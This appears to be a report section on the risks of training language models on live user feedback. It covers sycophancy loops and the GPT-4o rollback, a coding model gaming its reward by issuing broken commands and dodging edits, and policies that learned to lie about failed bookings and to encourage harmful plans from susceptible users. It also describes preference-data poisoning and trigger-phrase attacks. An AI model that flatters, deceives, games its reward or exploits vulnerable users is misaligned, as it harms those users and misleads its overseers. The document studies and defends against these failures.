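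A week is too short to see some effects. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), 2,028 British adults talked to an AI for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers altered the model's internal activations to make it more or less relationship-seeking, for example in how much emotion and interest in the user it expressed. At first, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the lead had shrunk to 4 points. A one-week test, covering only the first five sessions, would have measured an average lead of about 10 points.

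Running an engagement test for longer wouldn't necessarily fix this. People who talked to the relationship-seeking versions felt sadder when conversations ended, and this difference grew over the month. They also expressed a stronger intention to seek AI companionship in future, but four weeks of use brought no measurable benefit to their emotional or social health. Such a model could keep users coming back even as they enjoyed it less. However, participants followed a fixed schedule, so the trial doesn't show how much they would have used the AI by choice.

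*Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed Character.AI users twice and found that sustained companionship was associated with lower well-being and less human interaction. The survey is weaker evidence about cause than a randomised trial, but it is another reason not to treat more use as a benefit.

In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, helpfulness ratings barely differed between the relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding versions, and that difference stayed stable over the month. A developer could keep a small random group of users on the old version for a month after release, then ask both groups how helpful they find the model. Their answers would depend less on novelty than a week of engagement data does, though users would still miss confident errors they couldn't check.

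## Guarding against manipulation and self-reinforcing errors

Errors that raters miss do more damage when the raters' feedback trains the next version of the model. In online collection, the policy determines which responses raters see, their labels train the reward model, and the reward model is used to train the policy that writes the next responses. Fixed-batch collection has no such loop because raters label only the starting policy's responses.

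### One error over three rounds

Suppose 10% of a policy's responses flatter the user, and raters prefer a flattering response to an equally good plain one 55% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, that is a score gap of 0.2. If policy training reaches the best trade-off between reward and KL penalty, then

new odds of flattery = old odds × exp(score gap / β)

where β is the strength of the penalty. With β = 0.2, each round multiplies the odds by 2.7:

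| Round | Flattering responses before training | Comparisons with exactly one flattering response | Flattering responses after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 18% | 23% |
| 2 | 23% | 36% | 45% |
| 3 | 45% | 49% | 69% |

The raters were honest and the reward model learned their preference correctly, so its accuracy on new labels would look normal. Fresh labels correct an error that only the reward model makes, because raters see the responses it overrates and reject them. But they don't correct a bias that the raters share, and in this example every round of labels gives the reward model more evidence for that bias.

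The share keeps growing only if the KL penalty measures distance from the latest policy. If the penalty measured distance from the starting policy, the share would stay at 23% no matter how many rounds followed. DeepMind's continuous procedure measures distance from a running average of recent versions, which moves with the policy and so isn't a fixed reference point.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

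Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear. The best-documented case in a widely used product is an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. For example, if the main reward took 0.20 points off a flattering response and two new signals each added 0.12, either signal alone would leave a penalty of 0.08, but both together would produce a bonus of 0.04. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment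 and reports no test that removed one change at a time.

Offline tests generally looked good, and the small group of users in an A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but were more concerned about tone and style than sycophancy. No release test measured sycophancy directly. OpenAI relied on the users' reactions and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision. The company's A/B tests track thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so they partly measured the signal that the new reward had trained the model to raise.

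The release began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. The problem was clear by Sunday, and late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

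OpenAI promised to treat behavioural problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to test for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, run trials with volunteers before some releases, and announce even subtle updates. In its earlier statement, OpenAI blamed too much reliance on short-term feedback and said it planned to give long-term satisfaction much more weight.

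### Later episodes and current practice

OpenAI's figures, reported by Zalaba (2026) in *Egy korszak véget ér*, show that sycophantic answers fell from 14.5% for GPT-4o to under 6% for GPT-5 in targeted tests. In early measurements of real use, sycophancy fell by 69% for free users and 75% for paying ones. But some users found GPT-5 too formal, so OpenAI added touches such as "Good question". In a notice quoted in the forum thread *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, OpenAI said that internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy.

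Companies now also look for related problems. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* describes new test sets, including one for emotional reliance on the model. Anthropic used an automatic classifier to look for sycophancy in conversations where people asked Claude for personal guidance. In a passage quoted on Simon Willison's blog, the company reports finding it in 9% of these conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% about spirituality, differences that the average alone would hide.

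A rewarded habit can spread. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why its models began to mention goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. A reward for ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality favoured responses with these words in 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI checked. Nerdy responses made up only 2.5% of ChatGPT's output but contained 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, about 78 times as many per response as the rest.

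The habit then spread to responses without the Nerdy instructions. OpenAI also found many mentions of goblins in the supervised fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, and explains that training on a model's own outputs can reinforce such a habit. The company removed the reward and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, so it picked up the habit even though it never offered the Nerdy personality. This mistake was harmless and easy to count, but a slight increase in agreement with users could spread the same way and be much harder to notice.

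Cursor's fast updates exposed two other loopholes. Jackson and colleagues report that Composer learned to issue broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because the system discarded examples with broken commands instead of penalising them. It also learned to ask clarifying questions to avoid risky edits, since it received no penalty for code it didn't write. Meta's models of user reactions, by contrast, undervalued clarifying questions. Both companies used real users' behaviour, so the direction of the error depended on how they turned that behaviour into a reward.

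### Policies that single out susceptible users

A policy can also learn to treat some users worse than others. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct over several rounds on simulated users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. They used Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), which trains a policy on responses marked good or bad, without a separate reward model.

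In the first experiments, every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour. Some wanted encouragement to use drugs or commit violence. Others asked for a booking but couldn't see that the booking tool had failed, and they reacted badly when the model mentioned the error. Within a few rounds, the model learned to encourage the users who wanted drugs or violence and to tell those who wanted bookings that the bookings had succeeded. Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters also learned harmful behaviour.

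The researchers then made only 2% of users in the therapy-like conversations susceptible. The policy learned to recognise these users from details about them and encouraged their harmful plans, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. At first, the details implied that susceptible users were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but the result also held without that hint.

Such a policy can look better in a live test because the results are averaged over all users. If approval among the susceptible 2% rises from 20% to 90% and nobody else's changes, overall approval rises by 1.4 percentage points. A reviewer who read 100 random conversations would find two harmful ones on average, and would have a 13% chance of finding none.

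Williams and colleagues simulated user feedback instead of testing real users, partly for ethical reasons. Their results show that a policy can learn to target a minority, but not how many real people would reward such behaviour. Some real users do reward harmful responses. Liu and colleagues found a user in chat logs who praised the model for breaking its safety rules.

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, study how models become misaligned when they compete for an audience's approval. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes experiments with people in the United States, Britain and India on public policy, finance and health. It separately measures how often a model uses manipulative tactics and whether people's beliefs and decisions change. A developer needs both measurements because a model may use manipulative tactics without influencing people, or influence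 them through tactics that reviewers don't recognise.

### Votes meant to do harm

Some users may give misleading feedback on purpose. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested whether someone with an ordinary account could use only prompts and votes to change the answers a model later gives to everyone. They simulated the attack on 7-billion-parameter models. In the main tests, 200 of the 2,000 training examples were hostile and the rest were ordinary feedback.

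| What the hostile votes promoted | Chosen in multiple-choice tests before | Chosen after | In open-ended answers after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about an invented animal | 5% | 51–65% | Mostly absent |
| False financial news | 34% | 81% | Mostly absent |
| Insecure code | Not reported | 53% | 60% |

General ability hardly changed, so an ordinary benchmark would not have revealed the attack. The false claims appeared much less often in open-ended answers, which are closer to real use. In a preliminary test, they appeared in 16% of answers when half of 10,000 examples were hostile. The attack induced insecure code more easily, perhaps because the models could already write it.

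The number of hostile votes mattered more than their share of the data. In the financial news test, 100 hostile examples among 10,000 ordinary ones still produced the false answer 73% of the time. Hillel and colleagues suggest this is because hostile votes all push in the same direction, while ordinary feedback on other subjects does little to oppose them. A popular product therefore can't rely on a large volume of ordinary feedback to dilute an attack.

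The main experiments used KTO. The effect was smaller with DPO, at about 11% in multiple-choice tests and 5% in open-ended answers. Neither method trains a separate reward model, so these results don't show how much the same votes would affect one.

Earlier work does test reward models, but against attackers who can write the responses as well as the labels. *Best-of-Venom* (Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues, 2024) added comparisons that promoted positive or negative mentions of a company, organisation or group to two datasets, making up 1% of one and nearly 5% of the other. On the second dataset, how often the reward model preferred the promoted responses to the original good ones rose from an average of 22% to 88%. Its accuracy on ordinary comparisons stayed at 71.8%.

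Repeated training then amplified the bias. Baumgärtner and colleagues ran three rounds in which a policy learned from its highest-scoring responses. In 18 of 24 tests, the promoted mentions became more common over the rounds and ended up in at least 10% of responses. In ten tests, they appeared in 95% or more. The attack had also altered the policy's fine-tuning examples. Without that change, the researchers expect the attack to work mainly when the policy already produces the promoted content more than about 5% of the time.

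Larger models aren't reliably more resistant to poisoned preference data. In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2025) used DPO to train 22 models on data where 3% of comparisons promoted a brand or political subject whenever a certain phrase appeared in the prompt. The attack raised the rate at which models mentioned the promoted subject by 31 percentage points in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, 78 points in the 14-billion version and 54 points in the 32-billion version. In the Llama 2 family, the larger model resisted better. Most models behaved almost normally when the phrase was absent.

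### Whether a hired team is safer

An open crowd is more exposed to manipulation than a hired team, mainly because users choose their own prompts. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 concerns the subject an attacker cares about. A hired rater who makes 2,400 comparisons a week on randomly assigned prompts would see that subject about once a month. A user can raise it in every conversation and may be able to open several accounts.

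Hired raters are also harder for a policy to target. Williams and colleagues point out that the policy usually has no information about the annotator who will judge its response, so it can exploit only weaknesses common to the whole group. This protection disappears when annotators chat with the model themselves, as Anthropic's crowd workers did in 2022, because their messages reveal something about them.

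Raters on a hired team still share weaknesses. Williams and colleagues cite an experiment by Wen and colleagues (2024) in which training on human feedback made models better at convincing people that wrong answers were right. Checks for careless raters wouldn't catch this, because the raters were trying to answer correctly.

### Defences and the evidence for them

None of these studies tested a cap on how many labels each person can contribute, but Hillel and colleagues' results suggest that the cap should be a fixed number rather than a percentage. A limit of 1% would allow one person 100 labels in a dataset of 10,000, and 10,000 in a dataset of a million. With a limit of ten labels per update, an attacker would need ten accounts to contribute 100 labels to an update, so the cap works only if extra accounts are hard to create.

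A cap removes a smaller share of the information than of the labels, because labels from the same person are partly redundant. With the within-rater correlation of 0.05 used earlier, 100 labels from one person carry about as much information as 17 independent labels, and the first ten carry about as much as 7. A cap of ten therefore removes 90% of that person's labels but only about 60% of their information about average preferences. The developer can apply the cap only to training and keep the other labels for study.

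Holding labels for a few days before training on them gives the developer time to look for new accounts that all promote the same claim, though it also makes the training data less recent. OpenAI needed about two days after the full GPT-4o release to see that something was wrong. A system with Composer's five-hour cycle would make nine or ten updates in that time.

Review catches obvious problems more easily than subtle ones. Williams and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini remove conversations with harmful responses before each round of training. This filtering often reduced harmful behaviour, but no version of it worked best in every setting. In the booking task, the policy stopped lying about failed bookings but learned to talk users out of booking. Baumgärtner and colleagues also found automatic detection ineffective, because the hostile responses closely resembled ordinary good ones.

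A separate safety reward helps only if the other rewards can't outweigh it. Meta's experiment with Love reactions gave the safety reward a weight of 0.3, and safety violations still rose. A stricter rule would reject any response that scores too far below a reference response on safety, however much users like it.

Adding safety examples to the training data is a weaker measure. In the therapy-like conversations, it did little to reduce harmful behaviour even when these examples made up 75% of the data.

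The evidence for keeping a reward model away from untrusted feedback is better. Baumgärtner and colleagues used a clean reward model to rank responses from the manipulated policies. In the early rounds, it rarely chose the promoted responses. It began to choose them once they made up most of the candidates, so this defence has to be in place from the start. The researchers only used the clean model to rank existing responses and didn't train a policy against it. For a developer who collects open feedback, it is safest to train the main reward model on labels from trusted raters and give user reactions only a minor role, as Meta did after its version 12 failure.

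Standard benchmarks can miss harmful behaviour. The harmful policies that Williams and colleagues trained often scored no worse than the original model on sycophancy and toxicity benchmarks. When 2% of users were susceptible to manipulation, the scores didn't change at all. Adding safety examples improved some scores but didn't fix the behaviour.

Testing works better on conversations like those that supplied the feedback. A language model used to judge such conversations detected the harm in the therapy and political tasks but often missed the subtler manipulation in the other two. It also helps to send the same request with two descriptions of the user, one as independent and the other as easily led. The tone of the answers may differ, but the policy shouldn't encourage a dangerous plan in either case. These tests shouldn't be used for training or for choosing between reward models. Georgetown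 Law (2025) also proposes independent audits and public disclosure, which would make it harder for a company to overlook its own warning signs.

A staged release limits how many people a bad update reaches, but only if the developer's measurements at each stage can detect the problem. The GPT-4o update passed its small A/B test because users liked it. The drop in Composer's editing was easier to catch because Cursor was monitoring how often the model made edits.

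Restoring an old policy doesn't remove the cause of a fault, and the next round can reproduce it if the developer keeps the same labels and reward weights. The developer therefore needs to store each policy with its reward model, training data and settings, and to record which later models used its outputs. The goblins reached GPT-5.5 because the developer traced the fault too late. With these records, the developer can respond to a failure by setting aside the suspect labels, retraining the reward model from a version that predates them, and checking other models for the same fault.

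### Consent and privacy

A thumbs-up is useful for training only with the conversation it refers to, which may include medical details, a company's code or facts about another person. Someone who clicks it to be helpful may not realise that training uses the conversation too. The developer should explain this next to the button, ask separately for permission to train on the conversation and to show it to human reviewers, and let people refuse without losing access to the product. The user's permission isn't consent from a friend or patient the conversation describes.

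Companies already use conversations for testing as well as training. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5* system card reports estimates of harmful output on user traffic, with identifying details removed in compliance with the company's privacy policy. Removing names and addresses makes people harder to identify, but an unusual illness or a family dispute can still identify someone. Flattery and manipulation also matter most in sensitive conversations, so excluding these conversations protects privacy but leaves the reward model with less evidence about how to handle them.

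Privacy rules tend to remove the record of which labels came from the same account, but a developer needs it to cap a person's influence or withdraw an attacker's votes. A random code in place of the account name is enough for both, if the developer stores the key linking codes to names separately, restricts access to it and deletes it after a fixed period.

Deleting a conversation doesn't remove its effect on a reward model already trained on it. A developer who refits from the initial parameters can leave the conversation out next time, and should also remove it from replay buffers and stored copies. One-pass updating avoids storing conversations, but the developer has no simple way to remove the effect of one person's labels later. If users can withdraw their data, periodic refitting is the safer choice. The developer also has to delete or retrain older versions of the model that used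 the data, because rolling back to one would restore the data's influence.
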